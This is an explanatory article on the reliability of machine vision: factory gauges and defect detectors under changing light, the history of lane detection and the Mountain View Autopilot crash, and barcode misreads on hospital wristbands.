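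If the panel ages and loses a fifth of its brightness, the four pixels beside the edges drop to 120, 48, 32 and 112. With the threshold still at 110, the edges move outwards to 412.14 and 1612.98, and the same shaft measures 12.008 mm, nearly 6 µm more than before. The drawing is still right, but the fixed threshold no longer translates it correctly into pixels. Recalculating the halfway point for each image would correct this error, because the new threshold of 88 returns both edges to their original positions. It would not correct every change in the light, however. If somebody moved the panel so that light glanced off the sides of a polished shaft, the silhouette could shrink without any change in the overall brightness.

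Even with a steady lamp, dust, vibration and camera noise make repeated measurements vary. Suppose these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 µm, and the shafts' true diameters follow a bell curve centred on 12 mm with a standard deviation of 8 µm. About 1,240 of every 100,000 shafts are then outside the drawing's limits. A *false accept* is a bad part that passes, and a *false reject* is a good part that fails.

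| Gauge | False accepts per 100,000 shafts | False rejects per 100,000 shafts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 µm error | 365 | 1,660 |
| 2 µm error | 245 | 530 |
| 4 µm error, acceptance limits 8 µm stricter at each end | 10 | 16,700 |
| 4 µm error, dimmed panel, fixed threshold | 490 | 5,100 |

The first gauge accepts 29% of the bad shafts, because most of them are only slightly outside the limits. Stricter limits catch nearly all of these, but the factory then throws away a sixth of its good shafts. With the dimmed panel, every shaft looks thicker than it is, and the gauge accepts about three-quarters of the shafts that are too thin.

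### Qualifying the gauge

These rates depend on the measurement error, which engineers find by measuring known parts repeatedly. They might take ten shafts that span the tolerance range, measure each on a more accurate laboratory instrument, then run each through the gauge several times. They must reload the shaft each time so that the test includes clamping errors. The average difference from the laboratory value is the gauge's bias, and the scatter of the repeats is its repeatability. Engineers also repeat the test with other operators and on other days.

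The car industry commonly judges a gauge by dividing six standard deviations of its measurement error by the full width of the tolerance. A result below 10% is good, and one above 30% is normally unacceptable. The tolerance here is 40 µm wide, so the gauge with a standard deviation of 4 µm scores 60% and fails. The gauge with a standard deviation of 2 µm scores 30%, which is borderline, but it still accepts a fifth of the bad shafts.

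This qualification covers only the lamp, lens and clamp in use during the test. Many factories therefore run a few known parts through the gauge at the start of each shift, including some it should reject. This check could reveal the dimmed panel before the gauge passes a whole day's production, if one of the known parts is close enough to a limit.

Human inspectors often make mistakes too. *Computer Vision System for Welding Inspection of Liquefied Petroleum Gas Pressure Vessels* compares human inspectors with a vision system in a trial on 1,000 gas vessels, whose parts were checked before welding. The inspectors rejected 47.5% of the faulty items and 1.6% of the good ones. The vision system, which combined conventional image processing with deep learning, rejected 96.3% of the faulty items and 0.4% of the good ones.

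### Defects without a drawing

Inspectors can check a shaft's thickness against a drawing, but the drawing rarely specifies when a faint grinding mark looks bad enough to matter. Two inspectors can judge the same mark differently, and one inspector can judge it differently on different days. *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing* (2026) reports that quality staff sometimes mislabel images, and that the images it studied typically had no "gold standard" for comparison. A system's false-reject rate therefore partly measures how often it disagrees with whoever labeled the images.

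Textured products such as walnuts, woven fabric and brushed metal vary so much that a written rule for normal appearance would be very long and probably still incomplete. Learned detectors have therefore taken over much of their inspection. Some learn from labelled pictures of defects. Others, called anomaly detectors, learn only from pictures of good products and flag anything that looks different, which suits factories that have few defective examples.

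After detecting a mark, an inspection system still has to decide whether the part is bad. In *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion*, Ethirajulu Krishnaraj and Chopade (2026) at Bosch in India tested a system that inspects fuel injector needles. It turns each needle through a full circle and takes 36 pictures, 18 of the tip and sealing area and 18 of the shaft. One neural network marks possible defects around the seal, and another looks for bent shafts.

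When the system rejected a needle for any detection in any picture, it caught all 104 bad needles but also rejected 159 of the 276 good ones, or 57.6%. Because there were so many pictures of each needle, a false alarm in only 2.4% of them would produce that rate if errors were independent.

Ethirajulu Krishnaraj and Chopade then added ten written rules based on the factory's existing standards. Near the sealing line, for example, the rules allow one mark smaller than 18 by 18 pixels, but elsewhere in the lower part of the seat they allow marks up to 28 by 28. Engineers converted these limits from millimetres to pixels by photographing a precision scale at the needle's position. Applied to the same network outputs, the rules cut false rejects to 30 needles, or 10.9%, and the system still caught all 104 bad ones. With 104 bad needles tested, the true miss rate could still be as high as about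 3%, at 95% confidence.

The rules are exact, but the sizes they use come from the network. For boxes that matched hand-drawn ones, the overlap averaged 71% of the two boxes' combined area. If both boxes were squares, one centred inside the other, the inner one would be 16% narrower. A mark 33 pixels wide could therefore be measured as 28 and pass. The Bosch rules are easy to audit, but the system's mistakes can't be calculated from a measured error in micrometres, as the shaft gauge's can.

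### Rules and learned filters on the same parts

At Siemens, a hand-defined inspection system came before the learned one. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes a machine that inspects circuit boards after soldering. The machine measures properties such as how far a component has shifted or turned, and raises an alarm if a value is outside the limits a test engineer has set. A person then checks each alarm. About 99% of the alarms in the dataset were false calls, meaning the person found no defect.

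That figure is a share of alarms, not of everything inspected, so it doesn't mean the machine rejects most good joints. The measurements behind unnecessary alarms may also be correct. Engineers set strict limits because a missed defect costs more than an unnecessary check, and many joints outside those limits work well enough.

Pfab and Rothering trained models to dismiss false calls using the machine's measurements, aiming to remove at least 40% of the false calls while letting through no more than 1% of the real defects. They split the older half of the data at random into training and test sets, and two kinds of model met both targets on average. On the newer half, the same models let through 5% to 15% of the defects. The data had changed over time, and the engineers who run such machines also adjust the limits. The random split did not reveal this because it put examples from every period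 into both sets.

Such a filter is also hard to monitor. Once it dismisses an alarm, nobody looks at the board, so the factory stops collecting the labels it needs to detect a rise in missed defects. Pfab and Rothering suggest having a person inspect a sample of the dismissed boards.

Inspection studies need to report both false alarms and missed defects, because either is easy to reduce alone. On the Siemens data, a program that dismissed every alarm would be right 99.2% of the time and would catch no defects. *Glass Fall-Offs Detection for Glass Insulated Terminals via a Coarse-to-Fine Machine-Learning Framework* compares several hand-defined and learned methods on the same images of electrical terminals. One method, based on differences between neighbouring image patches, had a false-alarm rate of 0.85% but a missed-alarm rate of 93%.

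### Changing the lamp

Both rule-based programs and learned detectors struggle with small changes in position or lighting. *Product Inspection Methodology via Deep Learning* notes this problem in rule-based programs, and the usual argument for learned inspection is that it copes better with variation. In *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) released more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product to test anomaly detectors under harder conditions than earlier benchmarks. The products include transparent vials, metal cans, fabric and loose rice, and some defects are extremely small.

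The training pictures show good products under regular lighting. One hidden test set uses the same lighting, and a second shows the same scenes under lighting drawn at random from four to six conditions, such as underexposure, overexposure and an extra lamp. Comparing the two sets isolates the effect of the lighting. A new lamp probably has a larger effect than this comparison shows, because the second set still includes some regular lighting.

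The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of truly defective pixels that the detector marks with the share of its marked pixels that are truly defective. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2025 competition on this benchmark, along with scores for older methods. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that beat the competition's winner. It compares each patch of an image with stored patches from good products.

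| Detector | F1, regular light | F1, mixed light | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4% | 54.4% | 5% |
| ISVL, winner in 2025 | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |
| MSFlow, older method | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| EfficientAD, older method | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |

The newer detectors' average scores drop little when the light changes, partly because their designers varied the brightness of the training images. But an average over eight products can hide a complete failure on one of them. Under mixed light, SuperADD's score on rice rose slightly, from 73.8% to 74.3%, while its score on cans fell from 11.6% to 0.4%.

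These scores count pixels, so they don't give the share of bad products that would leave the factory. A detector that marks only half of a large stain has still caught the bad product. Roming and colleagues also describe failures that would matter in any scoring system, since their detector often fails to detect thin scratches on metal, a single hair in fruit jelly, and missing material, including an empty vial. A hand-defined check of the liquid level would easily catch the empty vial.

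Older benchmarks made the problem look nearly solved. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, tested one detector on both the original MVTec benchmark and its successor. It scored 99.7% on the old benchmark and 63.4% on the new one, where the score is how often a randomly chosen defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one (chance would give 50%). Lighting accounts for only part of the drop, because the new products and defects are also harder. Detectors also lost between 1.7 and 16 percentage points when *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the old benchmark's plain backgrounds with random textures.

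According to *From Benchmarks to Reality*, ageing lamps and stray light can change the lighting in a working factory, which may lead to false rejects. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) offers a remedy that uses up to eight pictures of products that someone has verified as good under the new conditions. For each position in the image, the method calculates how these pictures differ from one another and removes that kind of variation from the features the detector uses.

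On MVTec AD 2, the correction raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 68.7% to 83.6% for PatchCore, a widely used detector, which still left about one pair in six in the wrong order. On benchmarks without a deliberate change in conditions, the effects were small and sometimes negative. The method removes both variation caused by the lamp and normal variation between products, without distinguishing them, so a defect that resembles either may become harder to detect.

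## Lane markings: early detectors, road tests and crashes

Engineers cannot control the lighting on a motorway or hold a car in place. The sun moves, rain falls, and the lane markings are the main part of the scene that follows a standard. Road agencies paint them for human drivers, in set widths and in colours that stand out from the road. From the 1980s, engineers used those properties to define a lane as the space between two bright, nearly parallel stripes of known width on a flat, darker surface.

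### Seeing the road from above

In a camera image, the lines on either side of a lane get closer together and thinner with distance. With a focal length of 800 pixels, a stripe 15 cm wide covers 12 pixels at 10 metres but only 3 pixels at 40 metres, so a program can't look for stripes of one fixed pixel width. Massimo Bertozzi and Alberto Broggi solved this in GOLD (Generic Obstacle and Lane Detection), a system they developed in Parma in the 1990s. According to the University of Parma's project outline, *GOLD*, the program first redraws the image as a view from straight above, a step called inverse perspective mapping.

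If the road is flat, every pixel below the horizon shows exactly one point on it. For a level camera at height h with focal length f, a pixel v rows below the horizon and u columns right of centre shows the point

Z = f h / v ahead of the camera and X = h u / v to its right

This is Horswill's relation between image height and distance, solved for distance. In the redrawn picture, lane markings run almost vertically and keep the same width from bottom to top.

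GOLD also uses the flat road to find obstacles. It redraws the images from two cameras so that they match wherever the road is flat. Anything that sticks up looks different in the two redrawn images, and the lane finder ignores that area so that it doesn't mistake the edge of a van for a stripe.

The flat-road assumption is sensitive to small tilts. If the camera is 1.2 metres above the road and the car's nose dips by 1° under braking, the program places a point 10 metres away at 11.7 metres and a point 20 metres away at 28.2 metres. It overestimates widths in the same proportion, so a lane 3.5 metres wide appears to widen from 4.1 to 4.9 metres between those points. The parallel stripes therefore appear to spread apart by about 3°, and the program has to tolerate this or it will lose the lane whenever the driver brakes.

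### Finding the stripes

GOLD later steered ARGO, an ordinary car with two cameras behind the windscreen and a motor on the steering column. Broggi, Bertozzi and colleagues (1999) set out GOLD's rules in *The ARGO Autonomous Vehicle's Vision and Control Systems*. The program compares each pixel with two others in the same row, a fixed distance to its left and right. If either neighbour is brighter, the pixel scores zero. If the pixel is brighter than both, its score depends on the difference. Like AprilTag's local thresholds, this comparison works in shadow, because shaded paint is still brighter than the shaded asphalt on either side.

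The distance to the neighbours also limits how wide a detectable stripe can be. If they are 20 cm away, every pixel across a 15 cm stripe passes. An evenly lit patch of sunlight 40 cm wide or more scores zero, because every pixel in it has at least one neighbour that is just as bright. The comparison sets no minimum width, so a pale scratch or a thin streak of reflected light also passes, and later steps have to reject it.

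The program links touching pixels into chains and replaces each chain with a few straight segments. It keeps only the segments near the lane it found in the previous frame, searching a strip that is narrow near the car and wider far away, where a bend can appear quickly. Then it joins segments across gaps if they point in similar directions and are close enough. Each resulting line loses points if it is short, crooked or has gaps, and the program keeps the best one on each side. If that line doesn't reach the top of the picture, the program extends it with a straight line near the car and a parabola farther away.

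Finally, the program compares the left and right lines with a model of two parallel stripes one lane's width apart. The line with the better score has more influence on the result. If one line is missing, the program works out its position from the other. The model changes slowly during the drive to follow changes in lane width.

Most of this work fills in parts of the lane markings that the definition requires but the road lacks. Dashed stripes have gaps, paint wears off, and an overtaking car hides the left side of the lane. Filling the gaps lets the car keep going, but the car will follow a mostly reconstructed lane just as it would follow one marked in solid paint.

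### Tracking a curve

Ernst Dickmanns, at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, had already developed a more exact way to use earlier frames in the 1980s. The program in his test vehicle, a five-tonne Mercedes van called VaMoRs, kept a model of the road and the van's movement and used each new frame to correct it.

Road engineers let a bend tighten gradually so that drivers can turn the wheel at a steady rate. Dickmanns therefore described curvature as a straight-line function of distance along the road, c(l) = c₀ + c₁l. For gentle bends, a lane's sideways position at a distance x ahead is then

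y(x) = y₀ + ψx + c₀x²/2 + c₁x³/6

where y₀ is the lane's offset from the vehicle and ψ is the angle between them. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, c₀ is 0.001 per metre, so the lane has moved 1.25 metres to the side by 50 metres ahead.

Before each new picture, the program uses the van's speed and steering to predict these four numbers. It calculates where the stripes should appear and searches only small windows around those places, to limit the work for the slow computers of the time. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain values, then weights the prediction against the measurement. If the predicted position of a stripe has a typical error of 10 cm and the measured position has one of 20 cm, the measurement gets a weight of 10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2, so a stripe found 20 cm from its predicted position moves the estimate by 4 cm.

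In 1987, VaMoRs drove more than 20 km along a new stretch of autobahn, empty of other traffic, at up to 96 km/h. The filter makes such driving smooth because a false stripe in a single picture hardly affects the estimate. But a false stripe that stays in view, such as an old line showing beside a new one, can shift it considerably. With a steady weight of 0.2, ten pictures in a row would move the estimate nearly 18 of the 20 cm, which takes less than half a second at 25 pictures a second.

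### ARGO's tour of Italy

*GOLD* (Bertozzi and Broggi, 1998) reports tests over more than 3,000 km on an earlier vehicle, at up to 80 km/h. In June 1998, ARGO toured the Italian motorways for six days. The program steered while the driver controlled the speed, and a 200 MHz Pentium processor handled 25 pairs of images a second. The ARGO Project's *Statistical analysis of the tour* gives the results for each leg.

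| Leg | Distance | Share driven automatically | Longest automatic stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parma to Turin | 245 km | 93% | 23.4 km |
| Turin to Pavia | 175 km | 85% | 42.2 km |
| Pavia to Ferrara | 340 km | 86% | 54.3 km |
| Ferrara to Ancona | 260 km | 91% | 15.1 km |
| Ancona to Rome | 365 km | 91% | 20.8 km |
| Rome to Florence | 280 km | 95% | 30.6 km |
| Florence to Parma | 195 km | 95% | 25.9 km |

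If the shares refer to distance, the program steered for about 1,690 of 1,860 km, or 91%. A flyer from the ARGO Project gives a share of about 94% and a distance driven automatically of about 1,950 km, which is more than all seven legs combined, so the leg figures seem safer to use.

ARGO's road-test figures also show roughly how often somebody had to take over. Between Ferrara and Ancona, ARGO covered about 237 km automatically in stretches of at most 15.1 km, so there were at least 16 stretches and 15 interruptions. The same calculation for every leg gives at least 62 interruptions, or one every 30 km or 20 minutes, even with a 91% automatic share. Some interruptions were for toll stations and queues, where the driver had to switch the system off, so this is not a failure rate for the lane detector.

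The ARGO Project's *Detailed analysis of an hour of automatic driving* gives the causes of four interruptions one evening on the way to Ferrara. One came when ARGO passed through two tunnels near Vicenza, one when another vehicle hid the markings at the end of an overtaking manoeuvre, and two where the road had no markings. In the first two cases, the program detected the problem, warned the driver and handed back control. On the unmarked stretches, the driver switched it off. This is worrying if the program failed to detect the missing markings, because their absence is the clearest way a road can fail to meet its definition.

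Lighting also caused problems. Broggi and colleagues call the cheap cameras the weakest component of the system. At the end of a tunnel, the picture turned completely white for 100 to 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 2.5 to 5 metres. The ARGO Project's *Environmental Conditions* also describes reflections on the inside of the windscreen. The system worked better at night, when there were no shadows and the headlights lit the road evenly, much like the lamps in a factory.

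Hills tilted the view from above and shifted the car sideways in its lane, but this never caused serious problems because Italian motorway lanes are wide enough. Above about 95 km/h the car tended to weave within its lane, which Broggi and colleagues attribute to the steering control.

Motorway exits were harder because two lines fit the definition of the marking to follow. ARGO followed the marking on its right, which splits at an exit into a solid line for the exit and a dashed line for the lane. The driver had to press a button to choose between them. Broggi and colleagues also mention that the program selected the solid line where it saw two. That rule is sensible beside a hard shoulder, but at an exit it would presumably take the car off the motorway if nobody pressed the button. Both lines could be painted and detected correctly and the problem would remain, because the definition didn't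 specify which lane the car should be in.

### RALPH and the road's own texture

Three years earlier, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University had crossed the United States in a minivan steered by a program called RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler). *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering* (Pomerleau and Jochem, 1996) gives the distance as 2,850 miles. The researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!*. RALPH steered for about 98% of the way, and the researchers steered the other 50 or so miles.

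RALPH replaced ALVINN, a neural network that had learned to steer from a human driver's example. Jalopnik dates RALPH's construction to the first months of 1995, only a few months before it set out in July. In *RALPH*, Pomerleau (1995) divides the system's work into sampling the image, finding the road's curvature and finding the vehicle's offset from the lane centre.

RALPH relies on a looser definition than GOLD's. It also redraws part of the image as if seen from above, but then tests several possible curvatures. For each one, it shifts the rows of the picture sideways to undo that much bend and adds up the brightness in each column. When the curvature is right, everything that runs along the road lines up and the column totals show sharp peaks and dips, which blur together when it is wrong. The program picks the curvature with the sharpest totals, whether they come from paint, the edge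 of the shoulder, tyre tracks or the dark band of oil down the middle of a lane.

To find the offset, RALPH compares the column totals with a stored template of how the road looks when the vehicle is centred, and measures how far one must shift to match the other. The template can be changed to suit a new road, while the list of curvatures and the test for sharpness stay fixed. A driver can centre the vehicle on the new road and have RALPH record a template there, or RALPH can build one from the road farther ahead while still steering by the old template.

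People wrote RALPH's rule, but the road supplies part of its content. RALPH can therefore cross a stretch without paint, where GOLD's definition fails, but it is harder to check. Someone can measure the width of GOLD's stripes with a ruler, while a RALPH template is correct only if the vehicle was centred when the program recorded it and the texture still marks the same place a mile later. Much like ARGO, RALPH had trouble with low sun, wet glare, shadows under bridges, and markings that were worn, hidden or confused by road works.

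### Paint for cameras

Both programs used the lane paint already on the road. A road agency can also change the paint, and the properties that matter most for a camera are the line's width, its contrast and how much light it reflects back at night.

In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) national manual for signs and markings allows a normal line to be 4 to 6 inches wide. A 6-inch line looks as wide at 60 metres as a 4-inch line does at 40. If a detector needs the line to be a certain number of pixels wide, it can detect the 6-inch line from 50% farther away. In this example, the extra 20 metres takes about 0.6 seconds to drive at 70 mph.

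The comparison between neighbouring pixels depends on contrast. White paint contrasts strongly with fresh asphalt but weakly with pale concrete, so agencies add black beside or after the white on concrete. Whether this helps a camera depends on the program. With GOLD's kind of comparison and neighbours 20 cm away, a 5 cm black border along a 15 cm line would not help, because both neighbours would fall on the concrete beyond the black. A black patch in the gap after each dash wouldn't help that comparison either. A detector that looks for sharp edges, however, would benefit from a border of any visible width.

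At night, glass beads in the paint reflect headlight beams back towards the car. Rain covers the beads with a film of water that reflects much of the light forwards instead, so the line fades. The lamps of other cars also produce bright streaks on the wet road. These can be long, narrow and brighter than the asphalt on both sides, so a detector can mistake them for stripes while missing the real ones.

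Researchers have begun to test these effects with the cameras in real cars. *Effects of Pavement Marking Characteristics on Machine Vision Technology* describes an early test of width, colour, and dry and wet reflectivity. Potters Industries, which makes the glass beads, sponsored the test and so had an interest in the results. In *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues later tested markings for lane-centring systems and recommended improvements, aiming to reduce run-off-road crashes. *Pavement Markings to Support Automated Vehicles* (2025), from Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT), found that research was still lacking on contrast markings, the width of broken lines, and the pattern of dashes and gaps. It also found that it was unclear how the needs of human drivers and automated vehicles differ.

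The national manual gives advice all the same. Its current edition, from 2023, has a part on automated vehicles, which California has taken over in Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026). Agencies that want to help automated driving should consider, among other things:

- dotted lines that continue the edge of the main lane past entrance and exit ramps
- chevrons in the triangle of paved ground between a lane and its exit
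- the same style of contrast marking wherever the pavement is pale
- broken lines with uniform dashes and gaps

The first two would remove much of ARGO's trouble at exits, because the lane would still have a marked edge where the solid line turns off. All four make the markings more uniform, which helps any detector whose rule or training assumes that future roads will look like current ones.

The advice covers how a line should look when new. WisDOT, Wisconsin's transport department, reproduces the manual's statement that it does not address maintenance levels or minimum pavement conditions for automated driving. A different part of the manual requires agencies to have a method for keeping lines on faster roads above a minimum night-time brightness, but that minimum applies to dry roads, and regulators chose it for human eyes. Proving something about a lane detector would require a minimum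 brightness for the worst night of the year, and someone to repaint any line that fell below it.

### Buses that follow a painted line

A bus company can paint lines for its cameras to follow, as Rouen, in northern France, has done since 2001 on its TEOR bus routes. A camera behind the windscreen follows a double row of painted dashes leading into each stop, and the system steers the bus to within a few centimetres of the platform so that wheelchairs and pushchairs can roll on. The driver controls the speed and can take over the steering.

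This is close to the factory arrangement. The line has a pattern that other road markings don't share, and the bus needs it only near the stops, where it is moving slowly. The organisation that suffers from worn paint can have it renewed. A missed detection leaves a wide gap between the bus and the platform.

Las Vegas bought buses with the same kind of guidance as Rouen's for its MAX line, which opened in 2004, but abandoned the guidance. The usual explanation is that dust, oil and grease built up on the dry desert pavement and darkened the stripes, and strong sun reduced the contrast further, so the operator would have had to clean and repaint the line constantly. This fits the way such detectors fail, but it doesn't show how much of the trouble came from dirt, glare or the cost of cleaning. Both cities could use the same definition of a guide line, but keeping the markings consistent with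 it cost more in Las Vegas than in Rouen, which gets regular rain. Las Vegas drivers could also pull up to a platform without the guidance.

### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X drove into the end of a concrete barrier on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, at 71 mph, and the driver died. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, was steering. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records.

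The car was in the second lane from the left. The leftmost lane was an exit, separated from the car's lane by a gore, a long triangle of pavement with a painted line on each side, where nobody is supposed to drive. The gore began as a point and widened over 192 metres to 5.3 metres at the barrier. Autopilot steered left 5.9 seconds before the crash, just after the car passed the start of the gore. Two seconds later the car was in the middle of the gore. The vehicle it had been following was no longer in front of it, so it sped up from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. Autopilot gave no warning and did not brake.

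The line on the right of the gore, which was also the left edge of the Tesla's proper lane, was worn and faded along the first half. The line on the far side was much clearer. Tesla's engineers told the board that the system had probably lost track of its lane briefly, found a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. The board could not establish the exact reason.

The hand-written definition would have struggled here too. ARGO relied on the clearer of two lines and placed the other side of the lane one lane's width away. A program that did this with the bright line on the far side of the gore would have drawn a lane between the gore's two lines. A check for parallel stripes would not have reliably rejected this false lane, because if the gore widened evenly, its lines diverged by only 1.6°, less than the 3° or so that a slight dip of the car's nose can add between the lines of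 a real lane. Some 50 to 65 metres before the barrier, the gore was also as wide as the lanes around it.

The board attributed the steering error to limitations in Autopilot's vision software. Investigators checked the paint by driving the same stretch four days later with the sun in the same position, and they could see the lines despite some glare. The gore had no chevrons, which were optional, and the board concluded that their absence probably did not contribute. Tesla had told the board that the software in the car at the time would not have behaved differently with chevrons, though later versions might.

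That answer matters for anyone who hopes to make roads safe for machines by painting them. California added chevrons in July 2018. Human drivers can immediately understand them as "keep out", but a car with a camera can use them only if someone has written or trained a detector that does so, and a road agency can't tell which cars on its road have one.

The driver, who could still have corrected the error, was probably playing a game on a phone. Autopilot had already steered left in what appeared to be the same place on 27 February and 19 March, and both times the driver had pulled the car back within two seconds. "Almost led me to hit the median again this morning", the driver wrote to a friend after the second time. The board concluded that the crash was probably caused by the steering error and the driver's failure to respond, which it attributed to distraction and overreliance on Autopilot.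 It added that the car's method of checking attention was ineffective. When following another vehicle on a road like this one, Autopilot allowed three minutes without detecting hands on the wheel before its first alert.

Another car had crushed the barrier's crash cushion 11 days earlier. The board concluded that the Tesla's driver would most likely have survived if California had repaired the cushion in time. It had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other cushion at a left exit in the district, so human drivers had been hitting it for years as well.

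Tesla's instructions warned against using Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". The car enforced a weaker condition on the environment, because Autopilot would switch on wherever it could detect lane markings. Detecting a stripe rules out absent paint, but the stripe may not belong to the right lane, and at Mountain View the more visible line was the more dangerous one. A software update in June 2018 added an immediate alert for drivers without their hands on the wheel if the car detected unusual lane lines. The board did not know whether the alert would have prevented the crash.

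### Learned lane detection in 2025 and 2026

Neural networks now do most lane detection in cars, although engineers still write filters like GOLD's for cheap processors. The percentages reported for long drives have hardly changed since RALPH managed 98% in 1995. In 2015, the supplier Delphi sent a car with cameras, radar and lasers from San Francisco to New York, and Fox Business' *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* reports that it drove itself 99% of the way. One lesson was that cameras needed to read more kinds of lane markings. In 2025, Adam Ismail reported in *The Drive* that an add-on device did 99% of the driving when a couple crossed the country in an old Toyota Prius.

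These shares are a poor measure of progress in detection. RALPH's crew did all the braking and accelerating, while the newer systems did much more of the driving. The shares also leave out how many times someone took over and what would have happened if they hadn't. Access to the technology has changed more clearly than the percentages. In 1995, automated steering took two researchers and a specially equipped minivan, and people now fit such systems to used cars.

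Benchmarks give more direct evidence of where the gains lie. CULane, a large and widely used collection of frames from roads in Beijing, sorts its test images by difficulty, with separate groups for crowded roads, dazzling light, night, shadow and roads with no visible line. Its annotators drew lane lines where a driver would understand them to be, even behind other cars or where there was no paint. A detector of bright stripes has nothing to detect in many of those frames, so whatever a network gets right there is a gain on roads that don't fit the old definition.

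Networks also do worst on those frames. Leading detectors have achieved F1 scores, which account for both missed and false lines, above 90% on CULane's ordinary images but not far above 50% on the ones without visible lines. A network is probably a much smaller improvement over GOLD on a clean, well-painted motorway, since GOLD's successors already worked there. Testing this properly would require running both kinds of detector on the same frames, sorted by whether the markings meet the written definition, but benchmarks rarely include a carefully built hand-defined detector.

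The labels also change what counts as correct. "Where a driver would understand the lane to be" is a useful target, but it does not define the lane in terms of pixels, and two people may draw the line differently on a snowy road. Some newer systems steer by a network's prediction of the path a human driver would take, rather than by lane lines. Such a car can cross an unpainted junction that would have stopped ARGO. Engineers can still specify how much error its controller can tolerate, as the perception contracts for lane keeping do, but they can no longer measure a road to check whether it meets the detector's definition of a lane.

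## Barcodes and floor markers in daily use: hospitals and warehouses

A hospital wristband should be easier for machine vision to read than a road line, because the hospital prints the barcode, puts it on the patient and owns the scanners, and a published standard defines every bar. Warehouses with robots have similar control over the codes on their floors. Years of everyday use have tested both kinds of mark outside the laboratory.

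### Wrong identities from one wristband

Staff at Emory University in Atlanta measured blood sugar at the bedside with a handheld meter. They scanned the patient's wristband, and the result went to the record with the scanned patient number. The hospital began to suspect the barcodes when several results failed to reach the correct records (Higgins, 2011, *Improving patient safety by reducing sample identification errors*). Snyder, Carter and colleagues (2010, *Patient Misidentifications Caused by Errors in Standard Bar Code Technology*) took the misread wristbands out of use and rescanned them, along with fresh copies of the same codes, using five models of scanner. A single wristband could produce up to three different wrong patient numbers.

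The study's estimate was one wrong number in 84,000 scans. Charles Hawker, who wrote an editorial about it, called that rate "shocking" in a 2010 podcast named after the paper. Laboratories had expected one error in 2.8 million to 37 million barcodes, which would make Emory's rate 33 to 440 times the expected one. Corinne Fantz, who co-wrote the study, said in the same podcast that it was "more than 10-15 times" the accepted estimates.

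A difference in units may explain the conflict. Emory's wristbands used Code 128, and Ohio University's laboratory test of that code also found a worst case of one error in 2.8 million, but those were characters. If a patient number has ten characters, the expected rate becomes one error in 280,000 to 3.7 million wristbands, and Emory's rate was 3 to 44 times as high. Whether errors are counted per character or per wristband, the laboratory rate was too low an estimate for a hospital ward.

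### Streaks parallel to the bars

Wristband printers have a row of heating elements, and the label darkens wherever a hot element touches it. An element that fails or gets dirty leaves a white streak in the direction the label moves. Emory's bars ran in that direction too, so a streak could narrow a bar along its entire length.

Each Code 128 character has three bars and three spaces, totaling 11 modules in width. For the digit 7, the widths are 3, 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1, starting with a bar. Suppose two dead printhead elements each remove one module, from the right-hand edges of the second and third bars. The widths become 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, which is the pattern for 8. One dead element alone would leave an odd number of dark modules, which no Code 128 character has, so a reader that checks for this would reject it.

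Code 128 also has a check character that catches any error in a single character and misses about one in 103 readings with several random errors. Yet Snyder and colleagues found that this check had not detected the errors on the Emory wristbands. Fantz describes how some scanners bypassed the check by mistaking the code for Interleaved 2 of 5, a barcode type with no compulsory check character.

Like ink spread, a streak parallel to the bars affects every scan line the same way, so neither a majority vote nor rescanning helps. The patient also wears the same damaged wristband for days. Suppose one wristband in 10,000 has streaks and gives a wrong number on 12% of scans, while the others never fail. The average across all wristbands is about one error in 84,000 scans, but a patient with a streaked wristband who has four tests a day gets a wrong number about every two days.

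The expected rate may well have been right for the damage it accounted for. Fantz says it assumed ideal conditions, which exclude worn printers and wristbands that are scratched or written on.

### Scanners and remedies

The scanners differed greatly on the same damaged codes. According to Hawker, one brand reported errors and never substituted a wrong number, while others made many substitutions. The Roche ACCU-CHEK glucose meter had the highest error rate of the models tested. The standard defines a correct barcode, but each manufacturer had evidently decided how its scanners would treat an incorrect one. Emory's laboratory found that it was using more than ten scanner models.

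Roche later found a related fault in its own meters. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall CoaguChek XS Pro meters* (2013), a notice from the US medical device regulator, covers 4,467 bedside meters of two types. They could sometimes misread a patient's identity if the barcode was the wrong size or badly printed. Roche had confirmed errors with the thirteen-digit product code and told hospitals not to use it to identify patients. It also advised them to check each number against a downloaded patient list.

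Checking a scanned number against the list of current patients is easy and can catch almost all misreads. With 500 patients on the list and eight-digit numbers, a random wrong number would match another patient once in 200,000 times. The check is weaker if the hospital numbers patients in order of arrival, because current patients' numbers may then differ only in the last few digits.

Emory's main remedy was to rotate the printed barcode 90 degrees. A streak then crosses all the bars and leaves a white line that staff can see. The bars keep their width on either side of the line, so a scan that misses the streak reads the code correctly. Where the software can't rotate the code, a printer can add a solid black strip beneath it. A dead element leaves a white gap in the strip, but someone still has to look for it.

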